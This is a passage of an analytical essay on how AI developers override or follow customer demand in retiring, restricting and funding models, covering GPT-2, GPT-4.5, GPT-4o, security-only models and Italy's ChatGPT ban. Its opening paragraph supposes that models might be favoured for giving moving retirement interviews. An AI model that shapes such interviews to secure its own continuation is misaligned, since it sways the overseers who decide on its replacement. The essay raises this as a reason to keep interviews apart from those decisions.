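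If Anthropic made such exceptions often, it could affect which traits persist. A company that kept the models whose interviews it found most moving would favour models that give moving interviews. Opus 3 described itself as at peace with retirement, so its answers were hardly a plea for survival, and one exception is far too few to change a population. But the possibility is a good reason to keep interviews separate from decisions about which models to continue or use as a basis for successors.

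### Models that the public never gets to choose

Developers make some of their most important choices before customers have any say. In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but published only a small version, because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce deceptive text. It released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model that November. By then, two graduate students had trained and published a model of the same size. OpenAI lost little income by waiting, since GPT-2 was not a product, but it delayed the spread of such models by only a few months.

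Developers now restrict access to some models with special abilities in computer security. In August 2026, OpenAI opened two levels of access, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, to defenders it had approved, according to its *Changelog*. Google has a version of Gemini 4 Neon for defensive security work, which customers can use only with approval through its Fairwind Program, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

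These restrictions override demand, because criminals and many ordinary companies would presumably pay for the same abilities. But Google still sells the standard Gemini 4 Neon to any paying customer, so it gives up only the extra sales that the security version would have brought. Restricting access may even help sales if governments and banks prefer a supplier that vets its customers.

A model can also influence its successors without being released. In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth, a very large model still in training, but did not release it with the rest of the Llama 4 family. Meta distilled some of Behemoth's abilities into the smaller Llama 4 Maverick, which it did release. Behemoth's fitness was zero if measured by public downloads, but higher than that of most released models if measured by influence on successors.

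Anthropic's promise to preserve models "deployed for significant internal use" implies that it, too, expects to rely on some models it doesn't sell. Only the developer selects such models, but its staff are also users and may like flattery as much as anyone else does.

### Dividing the computing power

A developer has to divide its computing power between serving customers and developing new models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and training and about $2 billion to serving customers. Epoch also estimated that most of the $5 billion went to experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training of models that OpenAI released.

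On these figures, OpenAI spent roughly 70% of its computing budget on work that no customer was yet using. In the short run this went against customer demand, because those chips could have served existing models faster or more cheaply. But new models overtake old ones so quickly that a developer that gave every chip to its current customers would soon lose most of those customers. So most of this spending was probably a response to competition, and OpenAI's freedom was in choosing which experiments to run.

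The estimate covers one company in one year, and the balance may have shifted as use of AI has grown. Outsiders know even less about how developers divide their research spending. Zhang and colleagues note that no developer reports how much of its development budget goes to particular versions and how much to methods and data that later versions can reuse.

A shortage of chips can lead a developer to retire a model that people like. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 as a research preview in February 2025, priced at $75 per million input tokens. It described the model as very large and expensive to run. Less than two months later, it announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from the API in July. It said the newer GPT-4.1 matched or beat GPT-4.5 on many key abilities at much lower cost. GPT-4.1 was priced at $2 per million input tokens.

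GPT-4.5 can't have had many heavy users at such a price, so low demand may have contributed to its withdrawal. But OpenAI had chosen that high price because the model used so much computing power. With a cheaper design or more chips, many more customers might have used the same weights.

### When a government decides

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on this data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there and restored it on 28 April, after adding privacy information and a way to opt out of training, and asking users to confirm their age.

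People in Italy still wanted to use ChatGPT during the ban. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered, while more people in Italy used tools that get around internet blocks. OpenAI lost about a month of ordinary business in the country. The Garante changed how OpenAI offered ChatGPT but not the model's weights.

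In January 2025, the Garante issued a similar order against the chatbot of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek had already published the weights of its R1 model, so people in Italy could still download them or use a copy that another company hosted. An open model is harder for a regulator to remove from a country than a closed one, because the regulator would have to reach everyone who has a copy instead of giving orders to one company.

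### What overriding demand has cost

The cases differ in who got their way and in how much the developer lost by the decision. In the table, "created" means that a model's later use resulted from the developer's own decision.

| Case | Verdict | Main evidence | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most API retirements | Probably tracked demand | A fortieth of peak share left at notice, though a fixed calendar would also fit | Small, since most of the revenue had already come in |
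| Reasoning models in ChatGPT | Created demand | Daily use more than tripled among Plus subscribers after the default changed | More computing power per answer |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Created demand for its successor | Google rerouted all requests after 56 days | Customers who wanted a stable version may leave |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | Overrode demand, then tracked it | OpenAI brought it back within days | Public protest, and six more months of serving an extra model |
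| GPT-4o, February 2026 | Tracked low use that it had helped create, and overrode the remaining users | 0.1% of users a day, restricted access and reported safety concerns | Any subscribers who cancelled |
| Claude Opus 3 | Probably overrode weak demand | Anthropic kept serving it after retirement | The chips for one more model |
| Security models | Overrode demand | Only approved customers have access | Sales to everyone else |
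| GPT-4.5 in the API | Unclear | High running cost and a price to match | Customers who preferred it to GPT-4.1 |
| ChatGPT in Italy | A government overrode demand | Use of tools to evade the block rose | About a month of business in Italy |

None of these decisions seems to have cost a developer much compared with its total revenue. For every 100,000 subscribers who cancelled a $20-a-month plan over GPT-4o, OpenAI would lose $24 million a year, while a company of its size earns billions. Subscribers who stayed paid the same as before and used GPT-5.2 instead. A developer loses little money by retiring a model against customers' wishes, as long as they accept its next one.

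A developer that overrode demand when designing that next model could lose far more, because the estimates by Zhang and colleagues imply that even a few weeks' lag in capability sends many customers elsewhere. Most of the decisions in the table are about when to retire an old model or who may use a special one. None of them required a developer to keep selling a clearly less capable model to everybody while its rivals sold a better one.
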